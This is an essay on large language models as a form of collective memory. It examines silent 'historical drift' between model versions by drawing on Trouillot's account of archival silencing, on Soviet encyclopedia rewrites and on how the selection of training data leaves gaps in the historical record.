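# Language models as collective memory, and unannounced changes in what they say about the past

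## Collective memory and how a language model comes to speak about the past

Collective memory is what the members of a group share about their past and treat as important to who they are. Families, churches and nations pass it on through stories, schoolbooks, museums, monuments and anniversaries, and recently also through large language models. These programs learn statistical patterns from an enormous body of text and use them to produce new text. Most people use them through chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini. People ask these chatbots who started a war, how many died in a famine or who built a machine first. The companies that run the chatbots often replace the models, sometimes within months, so a chatbot's account of the past can change without anyone outside the company hearing of it.

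The question "Who invented the radio?" is a small example of how hard such differences are to see. Russia honours Alexander Popov with an annual Radio Day, while Italians credit Guglielmo Marconi. In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put this question and twenty similar disputes to eleven widely used models in twelve languages. Popov was mentioned in 85% of the answers when they asked in Russian, compared with 48% when they asked in other languages. At least 98% of the answers mentioned Marconi, both in Italian and in the other languages. The researchers only counted names, so an answer that mentioned Popov did not necessarily credit him with the invention.

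Someone who asks in English and gets an answer without Popov reads a fluent paragraph with no sign that a name is missing. To notice the omission, the reader would have to know about Popov already, or ask again in Russian enough times to rule out chance. Guey and colleagues compare the model to a monument "with no plaque announcing whose memory is being consulted". A reader can compare answers in two languages on the same day, but comparing two versions of one model is harder because the older version is often no longer available in the chatbot by the time anyone thinks to ask.

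### Collective memory and history

The French sociologist Maurice Halbwachs introduced the term "collective memory" in 1925. He held that people remember only within "social frames". In *Transformations between History and Memory*, Aleida Assmann (2008) explains these frames as structures of shared concerns, values, experiences and stories that a person adopts along with a group's "we". Halbwachs distinguished collective memory from the work of historians. In *The Collective Memory*, Halbwachs (1980) wrote that books and schools select and arrange events by rules that never applied to the groups who lived through them.

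Some critics reject the term "collective memory". Susan Sontag argued that only individuals remember, that each memory dies with its owner, and that what we call collective memory is a society's stipulation about what matters. Aleida Assmann agrees with much of this. She writes that nations and institutions don't have a memory as a brain does, but make one out of texts, images, ceremonies and monuments, and always leave things out. For language models, this selection matters more than the dispute over the term, because somebody chose the texts they were trained on.

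Her co-author Jan Assmann split Halbwachs's concept in two. Communicative memory is passed on in everyday talk and reaches back eighty to a hundred years. Cultural memory rests on texts, rites and monuments, needs specialists to maintain it, and can last for millennia. Jan Assmann (1995), in *Collective Memory and Cultural Identity*, adds that cultural memory exists both as an archive of possible material and as the part of that archive that people in each period take up and make relevant to their own time. A model's training text resembles the archive, and a reply to a user resembles the part taken up. The comparison is imperfect because, in *Communicative and Cultural Memory* (2008), he reserves the word "memory" for knowledge that bears on a group's identity. A chatbot's reply about Popov is not yet collective memory by that test. It becomes part of one if people accept it, repeat it and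 come to treat it as their own story. Whether they do is a question for experiments.

Psychologists use a similar definition. In *Collective memory*, Roediger and Abel (2015) describe it as, at its core, a form of memory that a group shares and that is central to its members' social identity. Roediger (2021), in *Three Facets of Collective Memory*, calls it "history as people remember it" and adds that historical fact often contradicts it. Roediger and Abel describe a study that shows how collective memory can change even when the facts do not. Older and younger Americans both listed the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki among the main events of the Second World War. On a scale from 0 (extremely negative) to 10 (extremely positive), the older group rated the bombings 8.0 and the younger group 3.4. The older group thought of the end of the war, while the younger group thought of dead civilians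 and radiation, a focus that reflects more recent history textbooks.

History as a discipline has a different aim from collective memory. Historians compare sources, preserve ambiguities, and correct one another in public. They also correct collective memory. Aleida Assmann, for example, credits Henri Rousso's book on the Vichy regime with making the French more ready to acknowledge wartime collaboration. A model can therefore faithfully reproduce what a nation remembers and still get the history wrong. Historical fidelity means agreeing with the documented record, including its central facts, real disagreements and gaps.

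### From training text to answer

*Wherever there is AI there is memory* (Öhman, 2025) compares making a model to refining oil, with human traces as the crude. In more detail, and with the later stages added, the process runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers assemble a pretraining corpus, the very large body of text from which the model will first learn. Much of it comes from the web. An event that left little digital text enters the corpus thinly or not at all.

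2. They filter the corpus. Rules and classifiers (small programs that sort documents into categories) automatically remove duplicates, spam and pages that look worthless or offensive. No person reads more than a sliver of what goes.

3. In pretraining, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each next token from the ones before it. After each batch of guesses an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability.

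4. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on smaller, chosen material: model answers that people wrote, or ratings by humans or other AI systems of which answer is better. Tone, length, caution and the readiness to discuss a subject at all depend heavily on this stage.

5. The developer, or a company building a product on the model, writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that precede the user's question. Users do not normally see it, and its owner can rewrite it in minutes without retraining anything.

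6. Many chatbots also retrieve web pages. The software runs a search and places the results in the model's input, so the answer now depends on a search ranking and on what the web holds that day.

7. The developer releases a new version after repeating some or all of these steps, often in the same chat window and under the same product name.

When a question arrives, the model computes a probability P(x<sub>t</sub> | x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>) for every token x<sub>t</sub> that might come next. The earlier tokens include the system prompt, any retrieved pages, the question and the answer so far. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After the words "The radio was invented by", the token that begins "Marconi" might get a probability of 0.7 and the one that begins "Popov" a probability of 0.05 (invented figures). Fine-tuning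 can reward accuracy and retrieval can supply a good document, but the prediction step doesn't check the text against an archive. A filter, a batch of ratings or one line in a system prompt can each lower a fact's probability enough that it drops out of the answers, and readers can't tell from an answer which of these caused the change.

### Historical drift and its lookalikes

Historical drift is a change between model versions, or over time, in what a model says about the past that no new evidence or scholarship explains. Such a change is silent when nobody announces it and the user cannot see it in the answer. The word implies no intent. A filter that removes graphic violence might thin out the accounts of a massacre although nobody who wrote the filter was thinking about history. (Archival scholars use the noun "silence" for something else, an absence in the record itself.)

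For a given question and fact, p is the share of answers that would include the fact if someone asked the same version of the model the question a very large number of times. Drift is a change in p while the question's wording, its language and the state of scholarship stay the same. A user who sees only single answers can mistake several other things for drift.

The most common reason two people get different answers is variation between runs. Suppose the probability p that an answer includes a given fact is 0.85, and two people each ask once. The chance that only one of them reads the fact is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15, or about one in four, even though the model has not changed. Jahrmann, Brandstetter and Glasauer (2025), in *ROBOPSY PL[AI]* observed this variation at an exhibition in Vienna, where visitors chose one of five models to narrate a game about the 1936 murder of the philosopher Moritz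 Schlick. The courses of action offered never repeated from one game to the next.

Their installation also produced random errors. Most games had the correct killer, a former student named Johann Nelböck, but some included people who never existed, and the physicist Ernst Mach appeared twenty years after his death. Such errors have no consistent direction and may disappear on the next run. If Mach appeared in nearly every game under one version and in none under the previous one, that would be drift rather than random error.

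With a fixed slant, p stays far from what the record warrants. The gap in mentions of Popov is a difference between languages at a single date, June 2026, so it doesn't show whether the same models treated Popov differently a year earlier. The same limit applies to much broader tests. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) supplies a dataset of 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions, each with a factual and a revisionist narrative to compare with a model's answer. A bad score shows slant, but detecting drift would require running the same test on an earlier or later version of the model.

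Some changes are justified revisions, which we should want. Jan Gross's book on Jedwabne, the Polish town where residents murdered their Jewish neighbours in July 1941, set off a passionate argument about Polish memory, as Aleida Assmann notes. Rewriting a reference work's entry in light of that research was justified, and changing a model's account would be too. To tell revision from drift, we need to ask which document or study justifies the new account and when it appeared. In a printed work, readers can look for a footnote. Release notes for a new model typically cover features and test scores, not changes in its account of a massacre.

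Drift can also make a model's account of the past more faithful. If a new version restores a fact that historians established fifty years ago, the change is still drift because no new evidence explains it. Users are no more able to notice this than a change that introduces an error.

### How many people ask a chatbot about the past

The most direct figures come from a January 2026 survey of 1,144 US adults, reported in *How Often Does the Public Use AI for Humanities Tasks?* (Fuqua and Townsend, 2026), which asked how often they used an AI tool for each of twelve tasks. The most common was learning about the history of a subject, which 46% had done at least once and 19% did daily or weekly. Regular use was more common among men (23%) than women (15%), and almost 60% of people aged 60 and over had never done it. "The history of a subject" covers the origins of jazz as well as the partition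 of India, so 46% is probably an upper bound on the share who have asked about events that nations dispute.

A larger survey a month later, described in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of US adults use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) puts the share who use them to search for information at 42%. If the two surveys are at all comparable, most Americans who use a chatbot have asked one about history. Six in ten adults also read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so some people get a model's account of the past without choosing to consult one.

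Use has also grown quickly elsewhere. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use of standalone AI systems across six countries rose from 18% to 34% in a year. Weekly use for finding information more than doubled, to 24%, and overtook making text and images as the main purpose.

None of this measures how much a model's answers influence people, who may forget them or check them elsewhere. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026), an audit of AI accounts of Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, describes the long-term consequences for individual and collective remembrance as still unclear.

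### What kind of memory a model is

Yasseri (2025), writing on the legal site Verfassungsblog, worries that language models standardize collective memory and put its diversity at risk, and he wants regulation to limit the damage. Societies have always standardized memory to some extent, shaping and transmitting shared narratives through formal procedures such as national curricula, often with the backing of policy. Language models could reduce diversity if millions of people put the same question to a handful of models and get much the same paragraph, leaving less room for the versions that a minority or a region tells.

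The radio question only partly supports the idea of standardization. Marconi's near-universal presence looks like standardization, but the rise in mentions of Popov in Russian fits only if each language community is getting its own standard account. That seems close to what national textbooks already do.

Each country's schoolbooks credit an inventor from that country. A language model can spread a revision of the standard account faster than schoolbooks can, because the revision reaches every user at once.

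Öhman argues that data are the material traces of past events, and that training condenses these traces without severing their link to those events, much as a dish still consists of its ingredients. He therefore rejects the usual picture of AI as an outside force that acts on human memory. In his view, the past itself gains agency in the present through chatbots, which he compares to the totems and gods through which earlier societies felt the authority of their ancestors. He fears that the dead will have too much say over the living, whereas other scholars fear that machines will take control of history, or that powerful groups will do so through machines.

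This describes pretraining well but the later stages less well, although Öhman acknowledges how much labour developers put into a model. A company can change a model's answers about a war within a day by rewriting the system prompt, without changing the training data. People in the present are then deciding how much of the past the model conveys. Öhman is right to look at power between past and present, but with historical drift the present may well be the side that holds it.

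Chatbots lack the features that readers of printed books relied on to catch changes. This weakens the sceptic's objection that the concern is overblown because a chatbot is one more fallible reference work. A sceptic could draw that objection from Shalizi (2026). *Aware of All Internet Traditions* treats generative AI as information retrieval and synthesis, and argues that it is a mechanized form of tradition, because it works by formula, as much of human culture does, and formulas are traditions. The sceptic could add that encyclopedias make mistakes, that search engines rank some pages above others, and that Aleida Assmann calls history textbooks the vehicles of national memory in all cultures. The objection is strong on accuracy, since a chatbot may well do better than a nationalist schoolbook.

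A printed book has a fixed text, so two pupils with the same edition read the same sentences, and a historian can compare a textbook from 1965 with one from 2005 to see how the pages on Hiroshima changed. A chatbot writes a new text for each question, and nobody has a copy unless the user saves it.

A book has its edition and date printed on its first pages. A chatbot may display a model name, but the same name can be used with different system prompts and search results, and it may not identify the exact version. Programmers can often request a snapshot, a dated version that should not change after release. Guey and colleagues recorded both the model names they requested and the version labels their supplier actually served, which someone typing into a chat window does not do.

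A model that answers from its parameters gives no citations by default and cannot reliably trace a sentence to the documents behind it. With web retrieval, the answer often comes with links, which let a reader check what it includes. The links are less useful for finding what the answer leaves out, whereas a traditional page of search results at least listed rival accounts together.

Many readers depend on one supplier. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT, up from 34% a year earlier, while about a quarter use Gemini, its nearest rival. Schools buy textbooks from different publishers in different years, so a new account of an event spreads slowly and old copies stay in use beside it. OpenAI can change ChatGPT for all its users within days, which also lets it correct mistakes faster than a textbook publisher can.

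## How archives and official histories produce omissions

People have already selected or revised most of what a language model can learn about the past. Clerks recorded some events, archivists kept some of the records, historians retold some of the stories, and governments occasionally ordered new versions. In *Silencing the Past*, the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot (1995) traces this process through the history of Haiti.

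Trouillot treats silence as something people do to a fact, "as a silencer silences a gun". He identifies four moments when this happens. People make sources by recording some events and not others, archives by collecting and ordering those sources, and narratives by drawing on the archives to tell a story. In the fourth, which he calls the moment of retrospective significance, they decide which stories matter.

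He warns that the moments overlap in practice, but he separates them because each kind of silence needs a different remedy. If no known source records an event, a newly discovered diary might help. It would do little for a man whom historians had read about for two centuries and passed over.

### The case of Colonel Sans Souci

In August 1791, enslaved people in the north of Saint-Domingue, France's most valuable colony, began an uprising that ended slavery there and led to Haiti's independence in January 1804. Jean-Baptiste Sans Souci commanded a rebel camp within the first months. He came from Africa, probably from the Congo, and rose to colonel in the army of Toussaint Louverture, the revolution's leading general. In 1802, Napoleon sent an expedition with secret orders to restore slavery. Louverture and his senior officers surrendered that spring, and several of the officers then fought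 for the French.

Colonel Sans Souci served with the French for less than a month before he took most of his troops into the mountains. Charles Leclerc, who commanded the French expedition, wrote to Napoleon that he had lost 400 men in a single day's offensive in September. One of the generals sent to hunt Sans Souci was Henry Christophe, his former superior. When Christophe and the other generals changed sides again that autumn, Sans Souci refused to serve under men who had just been fighting for France. He eventually agreed to talks and came with a small guard to Christophe's headquarters, where Christophe's soldiers bayoneted him to death. About ten years later Christophe, by then ruler of northern Haiti, built his favourite palace beside that plantation and called it Sans Souci.

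The sources were uneven from the start. Christophe commissioned a portrait from a British painter, but no picture of Colonel Sans Souci is known. Most of the former slaves could not write, and almost all the surviving letters and proclamations are in French. One of the earliest mentions of Sans Souci comes from a captured French official who spent one night in his camp and described him as "a very bad lot".

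The archive made the imbalance worse. Leclerc's successor, Donatien Rochambeau, preserved papers from the French command. They contain more than fifty entries on Philibert Fressinet, a minor French general, eleven on Christophe and one on Sans Souci. Fressinet sent reports to his superiors, and Sans Souci, a rebel in the mountains, did not. The number of entries therefore probably reflects how much paperwork a man produced for the French army more than how much he worried its commanders.

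Historians could still have written about Colonel Sans Souci. His rank and his part in the uprising had been in print since the late eighteenth century. Trouillot needed no new facts for his own account, which he built entirely from sources that exist in multiple copies. But earlier writers had usually mentioned Sans Souci in passing, as an incident in the war against France, without giving his rank or first name.

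The palace's name illustrates the role of significance. Frederick the Great of Prussia also had a palace called Sans Souci, at Potsdam, and an American doctor who visited Haiti about a decade after Christophe's death wrote that the king had borrowed the name from it. Later writers in English probably got the idea from the doctor. Hubert Cole, a biographer of Christophe, noticed that the murdered colonel had the same name, but treated this in half a sentence as an awkward coincidence.

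Trouillot thinks Christophe was absorbing a dead enemy. He points to a tradition from Dahomey, in West Africa, in which a conqueror built his palace over the body of the king he had killed and named it after him. A German geographer who sketched Christophe's palace eight days after his death repeatedly called its features European but never mentioned Potsdam, which weakens the rival explanation. But the evidence is circumstantial. No document records Christophe's reasons, and "sans souci" was also an everyday phrase for a carefree person, so his intention is much less certain than what historians left out.

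Educated Haitians, like foreigners, left him out. They knew about the murder but mostly preferred not to dwell on it, because a war among the revolutionaries spoiled the story of a united victory over France. The nineteenth-century Haitian historian Beaubrun Ardouin hated Christophe, but he took Christophe's side when describing a confrontation between the two revolutionaries, and wrote that the "Barbarian" had been defeated.

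### Erasing an event and banalizing it

The colonel is missing from the history of a revolution that was itself largely missing from histories written outside Haiti. In the book's next chapter, *An Unthinkable History*, Trouillot names two patterns of silencing: "formulas of erasure" and "formulas of banalization".

Formulas of erasure are ways of writing history that leave out an event or deny that it matters. The *Penguin Dictionary of Modern History*, a cheap and widely sold reference work covering 1789 to 1945, had no entry for Haiti or Saint-Domingue. Eric Hobsbawm's book on the age of revolutions scarcely mentions the Haitian Revolution. French historians mostly skipped it too, although France lost more men in Saint-Domingue than at Waterloo. Readers who already know about the revolution can notice this kind of omission by checking the index.

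Formulas of banalization keep the events but strip them of their revolutionary content. Trouillot found the model for these formulas in the writings of slave owners, who explained every act of resistance separately. In their accounts, one slave ran away because his master was unusually cruel, another was missing because he had not had enough to eat, and a third poisoned her mistress out of jealousy.

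If all three explanations are correct, a fact-checker would find nothing to change in the account, or in a thousand more like it. Readers would still not learn that enslaved people across the colony were resisting slavery, because no single case shows this. Trouillot makes the same point about histories that explain each convoy to Auschwitz separately.

Specialists on Haiti wrote in a similar way long after slavery ended. Many looked for royalists or other outsiders who might have prompted the uprising, and ignored evidence that the rebels had a programme of their own. In early negotiations, the rebels' leaders asked for three days a week to work their own gardens and for an end to the whip. Trouillot writes that most of these historians knew about the demands but did not discuss them, even to reject them.

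He attributes this to the inability of people at the time to conceive of a successful slave revolution, and to later historians taking over their assumptions. He doesn't blame political bias, since Hobsbawm and the editors of the Penguin dictionary left out the same revolution even though they would probably have disagreed about politics. When news of the uprising reached Paris in 1791, Jean-Pierre Brissot, a founding member of the Friends of the Blacks, told the French assembly that it must be false because fifty thousand slaves could not possibly have gathered so fast and acted together.

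Trouillot was describing the literature up to 1995. Historians have written a great deal about Haiti since, which was possible because the documents had survived the years of neglect.

Banalization is also the harder of the two patterns to catch in a chatbot's answer, because checking the sentences one at a time won't reveal it. Someone has to compare the whole answer with a fuller account of the event. Researchers do this when they score answers for sanitization, which is mentioning an event but leaving out or softening its central harmful facts.

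### Appraisal, provenance and finding aids

Archivists make omissions too, since they can't keep everything, but they have developed practices that let later readers see some of what is missing. *An archival perspective on pretraining data* (Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues, 2024) describes how the modern idea of a public archive developed after the French Revolution, and how archivists turned to appraisal and selection as their collections grew.

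Appraisal, the decision about which records are worth keeping, can create a permanent gap, since the papers an archivist rejects may be destroyed. If the archivist writes down the criteria and lists what was destroyed, a historian a century later at least knows that a district's court files once existed. Without such a list, the historian may conclude from the lack of files that the district was peaceful.

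Provenance is the documented origin and chain of custody of a record. Because we know that a French general assembled the Rochambeau papers, we can read a single entry on Colonel Sans Souci as a fact about French record-keeping. The University of Florida bought the papers through Sotheby's, but no record shows how they reached the auction house, so nobody can tell whether an earlier owner sold off or threw away part of the collection.

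Finding aids are the catalogues, inventories and guides that list what a collection holds. A poor one hides material the archive has, because few people will open a box labelled "miscellaneous". Material on the colonel sat more or less unnoticed in a published catalogue until the 1980s. A good finding aid also lets researchers measure an absence, as Trouillot did when he used the same catalogue to compare one entry with fifty.

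### Official rewriting

Omissions can result from neglect, but governments can also create them deliberately. The *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* was the Soviet Union's main general encyclopedia. According to the Wilson Center's *The Sources of Soviet Knowledge*, its three editions had tens of thousands of contributors and millions of readers. Volume V of the second edition carried an admiring article, with a portrait, on Lavrentiy Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police. Beria's rivals arrested him in 1953, a few months after Stalin's death, and had him shot that December.

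The publisher then sent subscribers a letter, quoted in Time magazine, which "recommends that pages 21, 22, 23 and 24 be removed", together with the portrait. The same envelope contained new pages, with pictures of the Bering Sea to fill the space. A translation in iBookBinding's *Soviet Censorship Bookbinding Tutorial* includes the advice to leave a margin when cutting, so that the new pages could be pasted onto it.

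The letter did not mention Beria. *The importance of being Bering*, a recollection in TheArticle, describes how Károly Simonyi, a professor in Budapest who subscribed to the encyclopedia, puzzled over the package until he read the pages that the publisher wanted him to destroy. Subscribers found out about the change because they had to make it themselves. Someone who opened a library copy ten years later, with the pages neatly replaced, would have seen a long article on the Bering Sea and perhaps noticed nothing odd. But some owners never cut out the old pages, and their copies are now collectors' items.

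An earlier case is closer to an unannounced change in a chatbot, because the text changed while the volume number stayed the same, much as a chatbot keeps its product name. Abraham Brumberg, who edited the American journal *Problems of Communism*, described two versions of Volume IX of the *Small Soviet Encyclopedia*, printed in Moscow in 1941. Franklin Roosevelt was a "spokesman of the American bourgeoisie" in some copies and "an outstanding American statesman" in others. The volume had gone to press on 28 March, and Brumberg infers that the printers had not finished all 90,000 copies when Germany invaded on 22 June and the Soviet view of the United States suddenly changed. The binders put in new pages, and no one sent out a letter about the change. The replacement paper was browner than the rest, but a reader with only one copy had little reason to wonder why.

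Readers with a full set of the larger encyclopedia could also follow Stalin's purges by comparing title pages. Time reported that the first edition listed fourteen editors in Volume One, in 1926, and that by Volume 37, in 1938, the purges had left only one of them. In 1982 the newest Soviet encyclopedia dropped all mention of the purges (The Christian Science Monitor, *Stalin's purges omitted in new Soviet encyclopedia*, 1982), although the country's leaders had denounced them in 1956 and no new research justified the cut. In the last months of the Soviet Union, the publishers told the Los Angeles Times that they wanted to tell the truth but no longer knew what it was (*When Facts Become Fiction*, 1991).

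School textbooks usually change before publication. In Japan the education ministry must approve them, and in the early 1980s it told the historian Saburō Ienaga to delete a passage on Unit 731, the army unit that killed prisoners in biological experiments in China. The ministry said scholars had not yet established the facts well enough for a schoolbook. Ienaga, who had been suing the ministry over earlier demands since 1965, sued again. In 1997 the Supreme Court ruled the Unit 731 demand unlawful.

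Pupils who used the approved book could not have known that a passage was missing, but Ienaga knew because he had written it and the ministry had to tell him to remove it. The ministry argued that textbooks should wait for evidence, which is legitimate in principle. The court looked at what historians had published by the time of the ministry's demand and found that there was enough evidence. Checking what had been published by the time of a change also distinguishes revision from drift in a language model.

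Memory laws prescribe or forbid particular statements about the past. Many early ones banned Holocaust denial. France's Gayssot Act of 1990, for instance, made it a crime to dispute the crimes against humanity that the Nuremberg tribunal had judged. Some later laws protect a nation's reputation. In 2018 Poland introduced a prison sentence of up to three years for publicly and falsely blaming the Polish nation for Nazi crimes, but dropped the criminal penalty later that year after protests from abroad.

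Article 4 of a French law of February 2005 required school curricula to recognize the "positive role" of the French presence overseas, especially in North Africa. Parliament passed the law with almost no debate. In March, a group of historians around Claude Liauzu, a specialist on colonialism, published a petition against it in *Le Monde*. The protests grew, and the government removed the requirement in early 2006.

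The French law would not have required teachers to say anything false. They could have taught the building of railways and hospitals in Algeria accurately and at length, and the law would still have produced banalization. Because parliaments publish their laws, historians could object to this one within weeks. It is much harder to see which lessons teachers shorten and which books authors decide not to write because of a law, since nobody publishes a list of them.

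People discovered each of these changes by comparing the text with another version, such as an uncut volume or a manuscript, but chatbot users rarely have another version to compare.

### Training corpora as informal archives

Desai and colleagues argue that the corpora behind language models are "informal archives". Archives and corpora are both large collections of cultural material that give other people access to knowledge, and both give power to whoever selects the material, describes it and controls access to it. They argue by analogy and report no new measurements, but the parallel they draw between appraisal and filtering is close.

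OpenAI, for example, built WebText, the corpus for its early model GPT-2, from pages that people had linked to on the discussion site Reddit. As a rough sign of quality, it required each link to have at least three "karma", a score based on other users' votes. This works as an appraisal rule, under which a local historian's careful page about a massacre is left out if no Reddit user shared it. Other developers score a page by how closely it resembles text they already consider good, such as Wikipedia. Researchers have measured whose writing such filters remove, but the developers who choose them tend to treat the choice as a technical one.

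Corpora also preserve text, though this is not their main purpose. C4, a widely used corpus, comes from a single crawl of the web in April 2019. So many people have copied it that its text will probably survive, including text from pages that their owners have since edited or deleted. It can't replace a proper web archive, because it lacks the pages' pictures and layout. A corpus is also hard to withdraw once it is in circulation. Researchers made BookCorpus for a modest experiment on sentence similarity, and Google then used it to train its language model BERT. The researchers no longer distribute BookCorpus, but copies remain available.

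Corpora are documented much less thoroughly than archives. Desai and colleagues found that most contain little or no information about where a text came from, and they want developers to record what they excluded and why, as archivists do. Some finding aids exist. ROOTS, a corpus in 59 languages built by more than a thousand researchers, has a public search tool. OpenAI published a list of WebText's most frequent web domains but never released the corpus. The companies behind today's leading chatbots generally keep their corpora private, so an outsider cannot do for them what Trouillot did with the Rochambeau catalogue.

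Trouillot's four moments correspond roughly to the stages of a model's production.

| Moment | In the colonel's case | Stage of a model's production | How a silence can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making sources | Most former slaves could not write, and no portrait of him is known | The digital text that exists before a developer collects any | Nobody wrote, scanned or translated an account |
| Making archives | The papers of the French command have one entry on him | Assembling and filtering the corpus | A rule or classifier discards the pages |
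| Making narratives | Historians left out his rank and first name | Pretraining, web retrieval and writing the answer | The fact is in the corpus but has a low probability of appearing in an answer |
| Assigning significance | Writers traced the palace's name to Potsdam | Fine-tuning and system prompts | Ratings or instructions favour answers that treat the fact as minor |

The rows overlap, as Trouillot's moments do. Fine-tuning, for instance, affects both which facts come up and how much weight they get. Users also help assign significance by repeating some answers and forgetting others.

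A test described in *The Presence of Absence*, by the historian Lorna Waddington (2026), shows why it is still useful to distinguish the stages at which omissions arise. In June 2025 Waddington asked four leading models to explain effective forest management. All four left out Indigenous practices, which environmental scholars have documented extensively, and a newer model did the same in March 2026. Waddington argues that generative AI inherits its silences from the archive, but this example only partly supports that view. The models supplied the missing material as soon as Waddington pointed out the gap, so the information had reached them. The omission seems to have arisen later, when the models selected what to include in an answer. The test was informal and used only one question. One model's explanation that it had "defaulted" to a Western framework is weak evidence, since Waddington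 also found that such explanations are unreliable.

### Where the comparison with archives fails

Archivists choose papers for people who may want them in a hundred years, while developers choose text mainly to make a model perform better. This difference matters most for rare documents. One newly found letter can overturn a historian's account of a battle, but one page among billions will usually do little to change the probabilities from which a model writes. A document can therefore pass every filter and still have no effect on the model's answers. Archives have no real equivalent of this problem, because a stored letter keeps its full value for whoever reads it.

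Records can have omissions that nobody intended. The Soviet government ordered the second edition of its encyclopedia to demonstrate the superiority of socialist culture, but people who build corpora rarely mean to write history. Trouillot describes how planters in the Caribbean often left newborn babies out of their registers of the people they enslaved. So many infants died that it was easier to wait and enter those who lived. The planters weren't hiding the births, which affected their future supply of labour. Slavery and racism formed the background, but the immediate cause was a bookkeeping habit, and historians can't count those children as a result. A filter that drops pages to improve a test score can create omissions in the same way.

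Language models resemble archives least when a reader tries to trace an answer to its source. Waddington once asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book published in Germany in 1938, and it pointed to an entry in Joseph Goebbels's diary. Waddington checked the diary and found the entry. In a later session, ChatGPT answered that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. An archive would have given the diary a shelf mark, which the next visitor could have used to request it.

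A search tool such as the one for ROOTS can show whether a text is in the corpus, but not whether that text produced a particular sentence. A historian who suspects an omission in a published history can still go back to the archive, but a chatbot's user has nothing comparable to consult. This makes a model's omissions harder to repair than the colonel's, even where they came about in much the same way.

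### Selection and omission

Trouillot accepts that every account of the past leaves things out, though a historian might object that an omission therefore proves nothing. He compares the most neutral chronicler imaginable to a sports commentator, who ignores the players on the bench and most of the crowd because nobody could follow the game if commentators described everything that happened. He also gives an example from his own writing. He first left out the exact date of Louverture's capture because it didn't seem to matter. When he supplies it, he writes 7 June 1802, although the original documents give the date in the revolutionary calendar, as the 18th of Prairial in year ten.

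So a missing fact is not in itself evidence of bias. Whether the omission matters depends on the fact's role in the story. In 200 words on the Haitian Revolution, a chatbot can reasonably leave out Colonel Sans Souci. If it leaves out that enslaved people began the revolution and won it, the answer is bad even if the rest is accurate, because the remaining facts don't explain what happened. Many cases fall between these two. For example, the importance of the fighting among the revolutionaries is a matter of interpretation. Trouillot has no formula for deciding such cases. He thinks historians should look for neglected sources, but doubts that more facts alone would produce a better history.

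The objection is weaker when an account changes over time. A commentator can defend an omission by saying that time is short and that the rules of the game decide what matters. But when a new version of a model drops a fact from answers of the same length to the same question, the event and the space available are unchanged, so they don't explain the omission.

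## How selecting training data removes parts of the record

A historical document can affect a language model's answers only after a long series of selections. Someone has to write it, preserve it, digitize it and put it online. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, has to reach it while it is still online, and the developer's filters have to keep it.

The historian Jordan Sand teaches with the diary of a sixteen-year-old schoolgirl, whom Sand calls Setsuko S. In August 1944, living in the Japanese countryside, she wrote about newspaper reports of mass suicide among Japanese civilians on Saipan. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, and it is not online. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Sand (2026) describes asking three chatbots what Setsuko had written about Saipan. Gemini wrongly described her as a typist on the island and presented a line from a soldier's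 diary that many websites quote as the opening of hers. ChatGPT made up quotations. DeepSeek correctly answered that it knew of no public record of the diary.

One question to three chatbots is only anecdotal evidence, but Sand's explanation of what they made up is plausible. Most English text that connects Japan with Saipan is about the battle there, so the models put Setsuko in the battle.

### From paper to readable text

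Parts of the record are lost before any computer is involved. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), which tests models built from old text as a tool for psychology, notes that surviving documents over-represent people who could write and had ties to institutions. Digitizing documents and building corpora can then make the imbalance worse.

Most surviving paper has never been scanned. The US National Archives (2026) holds 13.5 billion pieces of paper and had about 500 million digitized pages in its catalogue in April 2026. That is 3.7% if each piece of paper counts as one page, and the true share is probably lower because many sheets have writing on both sides. The National Archives' *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan* sets a target of 750 million pages by 2030, which would be under 6% of the archives' current paper holdings.

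Europeana's *Charting trends in digitisation of heritage collections* gives a higher figure for Europe, an average of 22% digitized in 2017. It isn't directly comparable, because it covers a mix of heritage institutions that chose to answer a survey. *Preserving the Past, Enabling the Future* (2024) found that archives across the Council of Europe's member states had digitized only a small portion of their holdings, and named data protection and copyright as major obstacles. The European Commission, reviewing progress up to November 2023, judged that the EU was still far from meeting its digitization targets for 2025 and 2030.

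Optical character recognition (OCR) software converts scanned pages into text that a model can be trained on, often badly. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, measured the effect of these errors while building talkie, a model trained only on English text from before 1931. For the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary OCR text reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer OCR systems based on language models make fewer mistakes, but the team found that these systems tended to insert modern facts into the old texts, which is arguably worse. Handwriting is even harder to convert, and *The Archive is Not a Toy*, by Polay, Farr and Jack, notes that most of the handwritten sources that archives have digitized have never been transcribed.

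Copyright also creates a gap in the record. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chronologic* that the supply of old text for training peaks in the century before 1930, because works from before 1931 are out of copyright in the United States. Text written for the web only becomes plentiful in the 1990s. Open corpora therefore probably contain relatively few books and newspapers from the decades in between, which include the Second World War, the partition of India and most of decolonization. The gap is probably smaller for commercial developers, who have trained on copyrighted works and been sued for it.

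Few people have measured how much of a historical collection ends up in a training corpus. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) comes close. To find historical documents that a model had not seen, the researchers searched training text for traces of a collection and marked 21% of the documents as seen. They think some of the matches were false, so the true overlap may be smaller.

### Pages that disappear or shut out crawlers

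Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that 38% of the web pages that existed in 2013 were gone ten years later. Old crawls may still hold copies of these pages, but a developer who builds the next training corpus from new crawls will not get them.

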